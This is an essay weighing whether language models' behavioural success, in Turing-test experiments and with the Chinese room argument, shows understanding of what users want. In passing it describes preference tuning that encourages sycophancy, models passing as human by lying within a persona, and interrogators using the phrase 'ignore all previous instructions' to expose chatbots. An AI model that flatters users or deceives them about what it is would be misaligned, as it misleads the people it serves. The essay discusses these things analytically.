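# Whether behavioural success shows that a language model understands what users want

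## What would it mean for a language model to understand what a user wants?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants run on such models, and people use them to write, edit, plan and ask for advice. Many requests depend on things the user has not spelled out, such as how formal an email should sound or which jokes would be out of place in a speech. A user who gets a suitable answer may well say that the assistant understood what she wanted. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about whether that description is ever correct, partly because "understand" and "what she wants" each have several meanings.

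Users see only what an assistant writes, so when they decide that it understands them, they are relying on an informal behavioural test. Such a test looks only at what a system says or does, not at how it produces that behaviour. The best known is the mathematician Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation passes for a person's.

### A condolence letter

Suppose a user tells an assistant that she likes "plain, warm prose", and later asks it for a condolence letter to a former neighbour whose husband has died. The model first writes a perceptive paragraph about her taste. It writes that she seems to distrust ornament, that for her a sentence's warmth comes from a remembered detail rather than an adjective, and that writers are most tempted to use phrases nobody would say aloud when the subject is grief. She feels that this describes her exactly, and the model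 then writes the letter.

The language model may have written that paragraph using a user model, meaning information about this particular user that it will also use in the letter and in whatever she asks for next. Or it may have written what perceptive critics tend to write about people who like plain prose, and would have written much the same for anyone who typed those three words. In that case, the letter itself may open with an ornate phrase like "in this time of profound sorrow".

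### Why training favours the perceptive paragraph

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with a vast collection of web pages, books and other text split into tokens (words or parts of words). The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) gives the examples of "mat" as the target after "the cat sat on the" and "Paris" as the target after a question about the capital of France. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to give the token that came next a higher probability. In symbols, it increases the sum of log P(next token | the tokens before it) over the whole collection. To write, the model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

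Books and web pages contain many passages in which one person describes another's taste well, such as an editor's letter to a novelist or a good review. A model that predicts these passages accurately has learned what perceptive descriptions sound like. It may also have learned to recognise a writer's taste from the preceding pages, because doing so makes a description of that taste easier to predict. But the training objective also rewards predicting stock phrases that sound insightful, and nothing in it tests whether a description fits the model's future user.

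The next stages turn a text predictor into an assistant. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions and good responses, then train it on people's ratings of answers or choices between them, which is called preference tuning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the standard method first trains a separate "reward model" to approximate the raters' judgements, then adjusts the language model to score well with it. A newer method trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model. Either way, preference tuning changes the model's weights. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that it does not add a detachable filter to a neutral core.

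A rater who compares two replies to the condolence request will probably favour the one that seems more attentive. But the rater is usually not the user, and has never seen which letters the user sends and which she rewrites. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that preferences about things like writing style vary from person to person. So preference tuning can reward replies that seem understanding even if they misjudge what a particular user wants. At worst, it encourages sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery that wins approval without serving the user.

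The way developers train language models is a reason to discount their fluent talk about a user's taste, but not to conclude that they have no understanding of that taste. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that we can infer little from the training objective about how a model fulfils it, and that surprisingly sophisticated mechanisms can form in response to a simple task. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to evolution, which produced animals that guard territory and form social bonds even though its goals are as simple as survival and reproduction.

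### Felt, semantic and functional understanding

Felt understanding is the conscious experience of grasping something, as when a joke suddenly makes sense. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, notes that some accounts of understanding require experience in addition to other conditions. Its examples resemble the condolence letter. A mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is means that the girl has not experienced it, not that she misunderstands the word. The review also considers it plausible that truly understanding a grieving person takes some experience of what grief is like.

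Semantic understanding means that a system's words mean something to the system itself, not only to its readers. A person who reads the word "warm" can draw on experience of warm rooms and warm voices. Whether the word means anything to a language model is disputed, and the philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that fluent behaviour could never settle the question. Researchers remain divided, and Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

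A system has functional understanding when it holds information in a form it can use correctly across new cases. Chen and colleagues contrast two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If a time is missing from the table, the first system fails, but the second can still make a prediction. In the functional sense, the second system understands falling objects better, despite its lower score. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a similar notion, on which a system understands something when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current systems often achieve this, though in a fractured way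 that falls short of scientific understanding.

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) use "understand" more loosely. They say a model functionally understands a task if it performs as well as a human expert, regardless of how it works internally. A memorised table of answers could meet that standard on a small, fixed task. They reply that a finite memory must fail somewhere if the tests are unlimited, which brings their definition closer to requiring success on new cases.

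To show which sense of understanding matters to the user, they imagine a chatbot, Z, that excels on every test anyone could devise but seemingly has no experience at all. Z's condolence letter would be as good as any, so the user could sign it and the neighbour would read what she needed to hear. Functional understanding is enough for this job. It is also necessary, because a model that describes plain, warm prose well but then writes something florid has failed the user.

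A reasonable objection is that some people turn to an assistant because they want someone to understand them. They want felt understanding, and a well-judged letter is no substitute. Chen and colleagues mention evidence that machine-made empathy loses its perceived value once users recognise it as artificial. But this is a wish for company more than for assistance. A subtler worry is that a system might need to experience grief to build a usable model of it. If so, the lack should show up in the letters, and functional tests could in principle detect it.

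Functional understanding also comes in degrees, and a model can understand one thing a user wants but not another. If a user wants prose that is plain and warm, a model might understand what she means by "plain", cutting adjectives and shortening sentences, but miss what she means by "warm". Saying only that it does or does not understand her would then be too coarse to be useful.

### Four things a user can want

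The literal request is what she asks for in words, here a condolence letter. Her stated preference is what she says she likes, which is plain, warm prose. Her revealed preference is what she chooses or rates highly. Shown several drafts, she might keep picking the one with long, musical sentences, even though she would never call it plain. The purpose behind all of these is presumably to comfort the neighbour with a letter that sounds as if it came from the user.

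According to *Alignment Revisited* (2025), the distinction between stated and revealed preferences comes from economics, marketing and the social sciences, where researchers have long known that what people say they prefer often differs from what they choose. Stated preferences tend towards ideals and socially desirable answers. Whether the two differ can also depend on what researchers measure. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that people's stated priorities matched their ratings of AI answers on some measures but not on others.

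*Should I State or Should I Show?*, a paper by the economists Ellis and Huang (2026), measures the gap in one narrow setting. Its 267 subjects chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf. One copy of the model Claude Opus 4.5 received a subject's past choices, another received the written instructions, and both predicted the subject's choices in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices got 74% right and the copy with the instructions got 71%. With only two past choices, the model predicted as accurately as it did with the instructions.

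The difference is small, and lotteries are very different from prose. But instructions that an AI wrote in the subjects' place predicted about as well as the choices did, so the difference came from people's trouble putting their preferences into words. When subjects had to pick one of the two agents, they also did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance. "Plain, warm prose" may similarly leave out much of what this user likes.

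A user's purpose can differ from what she literally asks for. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and ends up with an extremely long layover, even though the agent followed the instruction exactly. Developers write guidance about this problem. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith separate a user's immediate desires from her final goals and from "background desiderata", standards she might not mention even if asked to explain her goals. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten.

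OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its rules for its models, likewise says that an assistant should weigh the intent and context of an instruction along with its wording. Where the intent is unclear, the assistant may make a safe guess, state its assumptions or ask. It may also advise a user on a quarrel with a peer, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative. By the same logic, it could suggest that the neighbour might prefer a visit, but should not arrange one. Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for and don't show how often their models achieve it.

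The four can conflict over a single letter. A draft could satisfy the request and the stated preference and comfort the neighbour most, yet the user might still choose another draft when comparing the two.

### How much one reply proves

Functional understanding is about new cases, so a single paragraph can at most be evidence of it. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence as how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the hypothesis before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds afterwards.

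Suppose that a model that tracks a user's taste would write a perceptive paragraph like the one she received 95% of the time, and that a model that doesn't would write it 85% of the time. These figures are illustrative. Someone who began with even odds should now think it about 53% likely that the model tracks her taste. Of 100 models that track her taste, 95 would write the paragraph, and of 100 that don't, 85 would, so 95 of the 180 models that write it track her taste.

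She would have learned more if the paragraph had been missing. Only 5% of the tracking models omit it, compared with 15% of the others, so a reply without it should lower her estimate from 50% to 25%.

The quality of the paragraph matters only because it affects the two percentages. If models that do not track her taste wrote such paragraphs only 10% of the time, the same paragraph would raise the probability that this model tracks her taste from 50% to about 90%. Training makes the paragraph weaker evidence, because both of its main stages can teach a model to sound perceptive whether or not it tracks her taste. This raises the percentage for models that do not. Chen and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They argue that once developers have optimised a system for a measure, its performance on that measure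 is poor evidence of understanding.

More paragraphs would not help much either. Ten, if each counted as independent evidence, would raise even odds to about 75%. But they are not independent, because a habit of writing insightful openings would produce all ten. She would learn more from a letter that avoided a phrase she dislikes, if the dislike showed only in her earlier edits and few other people shared it, because a model that did not understand her taste would seldom avoid it.

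## What does passing the Turing test show?

A perceptive paragraph about someone's taste is weak evidence of understanding because so many kinds of system could have written it. A conversation seems like a harder test because the other person can question a vague answer, change the subject or ask a trick question. Turing proposed a test based on this kind of conversation, and since 2025 researchers have reported that language models can pass it.

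### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game. He argued that if the ordinary use of "machine" and "think" determined what the question meant, an opinion poll could answer it, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The person tries to help the interrogator, and the machine succeeds if the interrogator mistakes it for the person.

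The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* quotes Turing's 1950 forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. People often mistake this prediction about progress for the test's pass mark. Researchers can change the length of the game and the error rate without giving up the idea of the test. The entry also stresses that a machine that does well gives us good grounds to credit it with intelligence, but one that does badly may be intelligent too. For example, an intelligent machine that refused to lie would lose as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine.

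Turing expected people to object that passing the test would not show that a machine is conscious. The brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that we have no way of knowing that anyone other than ourselves feels emotions either. He argued that we attribute minds to other people because of how they behave, so we should accept the same evidence from a machine. He accepted that consciousness is mysterious but denied that we must solve the mystery before we can answer whether machines think.

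Turing's reply shows that anyone who demands direct proof of feeling from machines is asking for something that nobody can supply for their own friends, but it doesn't show that a machine that passes the test has any feeling of understanding. Turing's friend Robin Gandy later said that Turing meant his paper on the test less as a deep contribution to philosophy than as "propaganda" to make people take seriously the idea that computers could behave intelligently.

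For half a century, programs failed the Turing test. Judges could identify those entered for the Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test competition, by asking fairly simple questions. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman made headlines for fooling 33% of its judges, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such one-off contests were too small to show how an average interrogator would do.

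### The San Diego experiments

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game on a larger scale in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, and first released their results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to message a person and an AI system at the same time, then decided after at most five minutes which was the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

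Some earlier studies showed the judge only one witness. That makes the test easier for the machine to pass, because a judge who calls every witness human will pass every machine. With two witnesses, the judge can compare them directly and knows that exactly one is a person.

The language models played under one of two prompts. The plainer one told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and supplied recent news and the details that human participants knew. The other added a persona prompt, an instruction to play a particular character, in this case an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the AI as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

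| AI witness | Students | Online participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Even when GPT-4.5 had no persona prompt, interrogators correctly identified the human in only 64% of its games, which is about what Turing had forecast. With the prompt, they judged GPT-4.5 to be the human in nearly three quarters of games.

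The table includes ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules, as a control. The researchers wanted to show that interrogators could not tell Llama from a person, but a rate near 50% would also appear if the interrogators were bored and clicked at random, or if the interface was too clumsy to reveal a difference. Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time, so they were making some effort and the set-up could expose a machine. This is a coarse check, because interrogators who can spot ELIZA might still miss subtler differences between Llama and a person. The GPT-4.5 result depends less on this control, because random clicking would not produce 73% over 254 games.

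The ELIZA effect, people's tendency to attribute human qualities to simple programs, may explain some of the games that ELIZA won. But Jones and Bergen found that many interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it did not behave like the AI they knew. One wrote that it was sarcastic, another that an AI would not be so rude. Without a persona prompt, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA even though it can do far more, so the win rate does not rank systems by ability.

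Few interrogators asked the sort of questions Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games, asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots, such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, although people who think of doing this may be better judges anyway. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective approaches. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because the models' training text is full of descriptions of experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

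When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). Some of the most accurate verdicts were based on a witness not knowing something that any AI would know. So a model can do better in the test by hiding what it knows.

To test longer conversations, Jones and Bergen repeated the five-minute experiment with 205 new online participants and games of exactly fifteen minutes. They replaced GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. Over 396 games, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both language models were again given the persona prompt. The rates for Llama and ELIZA were about ten points lower than among online participants in the five-minute games. Longer conversations may help interrogators, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

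### Other judges, other languages

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to fail a Turing test in Finnish because Finnish makes up less of the training text than English and its everyday spoken form differs markedly from the formal one. Their 36 participants each questioned another participant and GPT-5.2. The games had no time limit and lasted from 30 to 100 minutes. Of the 36 judges, 17 correctly identified the human, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

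The model passed by the researchers' criterion, because the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. But with so few games, this is weak evidence that the judges could not tell the model from a human. Their score, on a scale from −1 (everyone wrong) to 1 (everyone right), was 0.03, with a margin of error of roughly a third of a point either way. The data are therefore also consistent with a population of judges who are right about two times in three. The study also did not include a simple chatbot such as ELIZA to test how well these judges could detect a machine.

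The judges' mistakes are more informative. They favoured language as evidence, but when they relied on it they were wrong significantly more often than right, with a score of −0.35. They took slang, missing commas and colloquial word forms as signs of a person, but the model could produce all of them. They scored 0.14 when they relied on signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and routines, and 0.29 when they relied on known quirks of language models. Judges guessing at random would not show this pattern, so these judges were applying theories about what humans sound like.

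According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said of the San Diego experiments that models can appear humanlike but may be less able to "figure out what it would take to appear human-like". In the Finnish study, Segersven and Henttonen gave GPT-5.2 the participants' description of the game and asked it to write its own role prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers. If the result holds up in a larger trial, Bergen's remark was true of GPT-4.5 but not of its successors.

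Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) ran a far bigger study of how well AI imitates people, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. It included 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges, covering conversation, word association, image captions and three visual tasks. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, but many of the models in it are much older. In most of the tests, judges saw a finished answer or transcript and marked it as human or machine without asking any questions. The study's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, reports that judges of conversations correctly identified people 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time. The average is about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

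When Zhang and colleagues let judges ask their own questions in a live game against GPT-3.5, the judges were right every time. The model sometimes announced that it was an AI, and it struggled to talk convincingly about values and emotions. Judges made some mistakes when the game used a Llama 3 model without safety restrictions, though they still got better as conversations grew longer. Much of the behaviour that exposed GPT-3.5 therefore came from its training as a polite and honest assistant, which has little to do with its intelligence.

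Simple computer classifiers, trained on examples from both humans and machines, often beat human judges. They identified 83% of machine-written image captions, while people identified 46%. A difference may therefore be measurable even when people cannot see it. General-purpose chatbots seem less suited to telling machines from humans. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, describes a study in which seven chatbots, acting as judges, identified only three AI participants across 98 tests.

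### The case for taking success seriously

The imitation game has advantages over most tests of AI. A fixed list of questions can leak into the training data, and a model can then do well from memory. An interrogator makes up questions on the spot and can press the witness on apparent weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that if a machine repeatedly survived questioning by people who knew that one witness was a machine, we would have at least a prima facie reason to think it intelligent. The San Diego results nearly fit that description.

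Passing for a member of a group is also harder than it sounds. Sociologists have used the imitation game for two decades to test whether outsiders can pass as insiders. Segersven and Henttonen report that even second-generation Finnish Somalis, who grew up in Finland, found majority Finns difficult to imitate. People normally learn to do this by living among those they imitate. On this view, critics who call a model's performance surface mimicry underestimate how much one has to know to imitate people convincingly.

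In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen (not the Bergen who worked on the experiments) went further, arguing in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their main argument, which is that we infer that other people understand from their conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads. They say that no single test decides the matter but evidence accumulates, and that demanding more of a machine would be a bias in favour of humans.

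This is Turing's reply to Jefferson, now backed by seventy-five years of results. But the four authors base their case for general intelligence mostly on what models can do outside the Turing test. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest includes basic literacy and passing as human in conversation, the second includes expert achievements such as gold medals in academic olympiads, and the third includes revolutionary scientific discoveries. In early 2026 they judged that leading models had reached the first two levels.

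### Is it really a test of intelligence?

Some critics object to how researchers ran the tests, because the games were short and the judges were amateurs with nothing at stake. The fifteen-minute replication partly answers the complaint about time. The Finnish games were longer still, although the judges there typically asked only about five questions. Nobody knows how the same models would do in games lasting several hours.

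The evidence is mixed on whether expertise helps people spot machines. In San Diego, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made interrogators reliably more accurate. Zhang and colleagues found that 33 AI experts were better than other people at spotting machine answers, but ordinary judges did not improve significantly when told after each trial whether they had been right. Skilled judges with a financial stake in the outcome might well catch today's models. That would weaken the claim that nobody can tell models from people, but the models would still have passed the test in conversation with hundreds of ordinary people.

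A more damaging objection is that the game measures humanlikeness. Jones and Bergen largely accept this, but argue that it measures something narrower, which is how well a witness matches the interrogator's idea of a human and departs from the interrogator's idea of an AI. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human more often than they did real people. The students and online volunteers were not told to act like anyone in particular, while GPT-4.5 was playing a character that the researchers had picked because it did well in a trial run. The researchers suggest that people might have matched the model if they had also been asked to play an introverted nineteen-year-old who uses slang.

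They deny that the models won by cheap tricks alone, since to pass, a witness has to seem more human than a real person in at least half of its games. This is a fair point, because a model that could not follow the conversation would lose however good its slang was. But the persona prompt roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without changing the model's weights, so whatever it knew or understood was available under both prompts. The higher win rate is better evidence of what the model can do, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the persona it is given.

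CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) describes a *Science* article by researchers who think the field should stop judging AI by its resemblance to people. Zhang and colleagues' results from the image captioning task give this view some support, because the models with the most accurate captions were often not the ones that were best at passing for human.

One argument for the test is that we judge other people by their behaviour too. The philosopher Tim Maudlin answered it in the comments at Daily Nous. He thinks a huge table of stored replies could in principle pass the test without any intelligence, but he also makes a simpler point about evidence. A shopper can tell at a glance that something is a fruit until she learns that the shop is full of skilful imitations, because a glance is good evidence only when imitations are rare. Similarly, when a person talks sensibly about grief, we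 already know that she has a human brain and a human life, and we know of few ways she could talk like that without understanding. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing about grief may have other ways to do it, so the same words can be weaker evidence of understanding when they come from the model.

I find no bias in that reasoning, but it only weakens this kind of evidence and does not show that the model lacks understanding.

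In *AI and the human mind*, a reply to the comment in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that we know language models work by statistical prediction of tokens, and that this explains their behaviour without any need to suppose that they understand, whereas there is no such rival explanation for humans. But a simple training objective can produce sophisticated mechanisms, as Beckmann and Queloz argue, and those might include understanding. Nor can a mechanical explanation of a model's speech by itself show that the model understands nothing, since a complete account of how neurons produce speech would not show that about people.

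### A stranger who wants nothing written

Even if all these disputes were settled in the model's favour, and passing the Turing test were strong evidence of general intelligence, the user with the condolence letter would still have learned very little about whether the model understands what she wants.

The interrogator in the game is a stranger whom the model will never talk to again. The model doesn't need to find out what this person likes, remember it or use it in a piece of work. The interrogator wants only to identify the human, and the model's task is to prevent that. As Jones told UC San Diego, "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models." An assistant that worked against its users' wishes in this way would be useless to them.

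The persona that succeeds in the Turing test would make a poor assistant, because it writes in slang and benefits from seeming ignorant, and neither would help a user write a condolence letter to a widow. The win rates also did not reflect the difference that matters most to users. GPT-4o without a persona prompt failed as badly as ELIZA, although only GPT-4o could draft such a letter and revise it on request.

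Passing the Turing test is somewhat relevant to whether a model understands what a user wants. To keep up a conversation with someone who may ask anything, a model has to work out the point of a question, notice a joke and remember what it said earlier. These skills are a modest form of functional understanding, and an assistant needs them before it can understand what anyone wants. But a model could have them all and still write the same letter for every user who asked for plain, warm prose, even if they meant different things by it. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that a model tracks a particular user's taste.

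The game could be closer to her problem if the model wrote as this particular user and someone who knows her, such as the neighbour, had to choose between the model's letter and one she had written herself. To pass, the model would need information about her that no generic persona could supply. Even so, the neighbour could only judge whether the letter sounded like her. The user might still refuse to send the winning letter because it mentioned the husband's last weeks in hospital, which she had wanted to leave out.

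## Does the Chinese room argument rule out understanding?

The imitation game treats good answers as evidence that whatever produced them understands. *Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) argues that a computer program could give perfect answers and still understand nothing. If this argument works, it applies to every language model, however good its answers are.

### Inside the room

Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story leaves out whether he ate it, but the program could work out that he didn't by using a "script" its programmers had supplied of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story.

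Searle imagines doing the program's job himself. He knows no Chinese, and he sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rulebook. He uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to hand back in response to which others, identifying them only by shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he returns answers. Eventually nobody outside can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories just as well, but he understands those stories, whereas he doesn't even know that the Chinese story mentions a hamburger.

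In a later version, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, has someone pass in symbols that ask for his favourite colour. By following the rules he replies that it is blue, though he also likes green a lot. He has no idea that he has expressed a preference, and it need not be his own. The same article sets out the argument in steps:

1. Programs are formal. They consist of rules for manipulating symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
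2. Minds have contents. A thought about an election is about the election.
3. Form by itself is neither the same thing as content nor enough to produce it.
4. So running a program is not enough to have a mind.

Searle calls the form "syntax" and the content "semantics". The room is meant to support the third premise, since the man has all the syntax but no semantic understanding of Chinese.

Searle's argument targets "strong AI", the view that the right program is all a mind requires. People often take its conclusion to be broader than that. Searle thinks machines can think, because he regards brains as machines, and he leaves open whether something made of silicon could. He also accepts that understanding comes in degrees. He says he understands some French and less German, but he puts a computer's understanding at zero.

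### Does the whole room understand?

The most common objection, known as the systems reply, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not. The system includes the rulebook, notes and stock of symbols, and the man is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer.

Searle answers by having the man memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The man can now leave the room, since nothing in the system lies outside him, but he still doesn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. Searle concludes that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, neither does the system, because the system is just a part of him.

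That last step is the weak one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several objections to it. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that something inside a person may have an ability that the person lacks. Parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them on paper. David Cole, who wrote the entry, imagines people outside asking the room personal questions, such as how tall it is or what it had for breakfast. Searle's own height and breakfast don't affect the Chinese answers. So if running the program creates someone who understands Chinese, that someone is not Searle, and we can't infer from his ignorance what the other one knows. Philosophers call this the virtual mind reply. It fits the favourite colour example, because any preference for blue would not be the man's.

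Searle considers a version of this idea, granting for the sake of argument that the man contains two subsystems, one for each language. He says the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He argues that his opponents beg the question, because their only reason for saying that the Chinese subsystem understands is that it passes the Turing test.

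Searle can fairly complain that anyone who insists the system must understand is assuming what they need to prove. But he does the same when he describes the Chinese subsystem as nothing more than one squiggle following another. The thought experiment shows that the man does not understand, but it leaves open whether anything else does. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the stalemate to both sides arguing about who in the room understands without first agreeing on what understanding is. It proposes looking at the rulebook instead. If Chinese speakers can ask about any arithmetic sum, the rulebook cannot be a finite list of replies.

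### Robots, simulated brains and other people

Defenders of the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, but suggest that a computer in a robot with a camera and arms could learn by seeing and handling hamburgers. Searle responds by imagining his room inside the robot's head. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and only has more symbols.

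According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that Searle's example shows only that a man with a rulebook is the wrong kind of link between symbols and the things they stand for. Another kind of link might work. But Searle makes a good point that the robot reply gives up strong AI, because if the robot understands through its dealings with the world, the program alone was not enough. His conclusion survives this reply, but it matters less because people use programs that are connected to the world. Van Duijn and colleagues apply the term "language model" to systems that process images and tool commands as well as text. If connections to the world can supply meaning, some current systems may already have a few of the right ones.

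The brain-simulator reply is that a program reproducing every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain must understand Chinese if the speaker does. Searle replaces the program with a man who opens and shuts valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The correct Chinese answers come out, yet neither the man nor the pipes understand them. In Searle's view, the simulation copies the pattern of firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

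In the original room, Searle could report that he himself did not understand. The argument now relies on his intuition that plumbing can't understand, and such intuitions may be unreliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a science fiction story, cited by the psychologist Steven Pinker, in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think because human heads are full of meat.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn sharpened the difficulty. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to the same inputs with the same outputs. She would keep talking exactly as before, but if Searle is right, at some point she would stop meaning anything by what she said. This is hard to believe, though not contradictory, and Searle needs to explain what neurons contribute to understanding beyond their effects on one another. He says this is an empirical question.

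The other-minds reply is that we should judge machines by their behaviour because we judge other people that way. Turing gave the same reply to Jefferson. Searle responds in a single paragraph that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that the room shows this must be more than computation with the right output.

These are separate questions, but the first still needs an answer, and Searle gives one elsewhere in the paper. He says we attribute minds to dogs and apes partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin much like ours. He grants that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a perfectly humanlike robot until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. So he treats behaviour as real evidence of a mind, but evidence that can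 be cancelled by learning the mechanism. This is close to Maudlin's point about the shop full of imitation fruit.

Critics of the Chinese room argument reply that if perfect imitators behaved exactly like beings that understand, natural selection could never have favoured understanding. But understanding may have evolved because it was the way to get that behaviour from the materials available.

### What the argument establishes

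The AI researchers Simon and Eisenstadt drew a sensible distinction in 2002. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that Searle refuted the claim that any program that passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands, but deny that he refuted the claim that some programs do. The Chinese room shows that passing the test doesn't guarantee understanding. To show that no program can understand, Searle needs his third premise to be true of every program, and one man's ignorance of Chinese cannot establish that.

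Searle came to regard it as a logical truth that manipulating formal symbols is not enough to produce meaning, because symbols have only the meaning someone assigns to them. The philosopher David Chalmers answered with a parody: recipes are formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse a written recipe with the process of following it. Similarly, a program does nothing until it is run, but a running program is a physical process whose effects depend on how the program organises it.

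Searle replies that strong AI treats the physical details as irrelevant, so its defenders cannot appeal to them. They can still argue that the pattern of causes and effects is what matters, and that many materials could share it. The central disagreement is whether such a pattern could be enough for meaning, and the Chinese room does not resolve it.

### A rulebook that nobody wrote

Schank's programmers wrote their scripts by hand, whereas training sets a language model's weights. Searle's man works with words as separate symbols, but Schüle explains that a language model represents each token as a point in a space with many dimensions, where words that people use in similar ways tend to lie near one another. The representation also shifts with context, so "play" is represented differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play".

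Some philosophers think the difference between a trained network and a hand-written script matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Andy Clark, who agreed in 1991 that Schank's program knew nothing about restaurants but thought the argument might not apply to neural networks, because their structure is finer and more flexible. A trained network also has a history of learning, which a hand-written script lacks. Fred Dretske held that a state has genuine content only if it has a history of natural selection or learning. He thought most machines fail this condition, but a system that learns could in principle meet it.

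A person could still run a trained network by hand. Searle had already extended his argument to neural networks by imagining a "Chinese gym" full of English speakers who know no Chinese, each doing the work of one or more nodes. One man working step by step can compute anything that a network computes in parallel, so he could replace the whole gym. If the original argument is sound, it applies to trained networks too.

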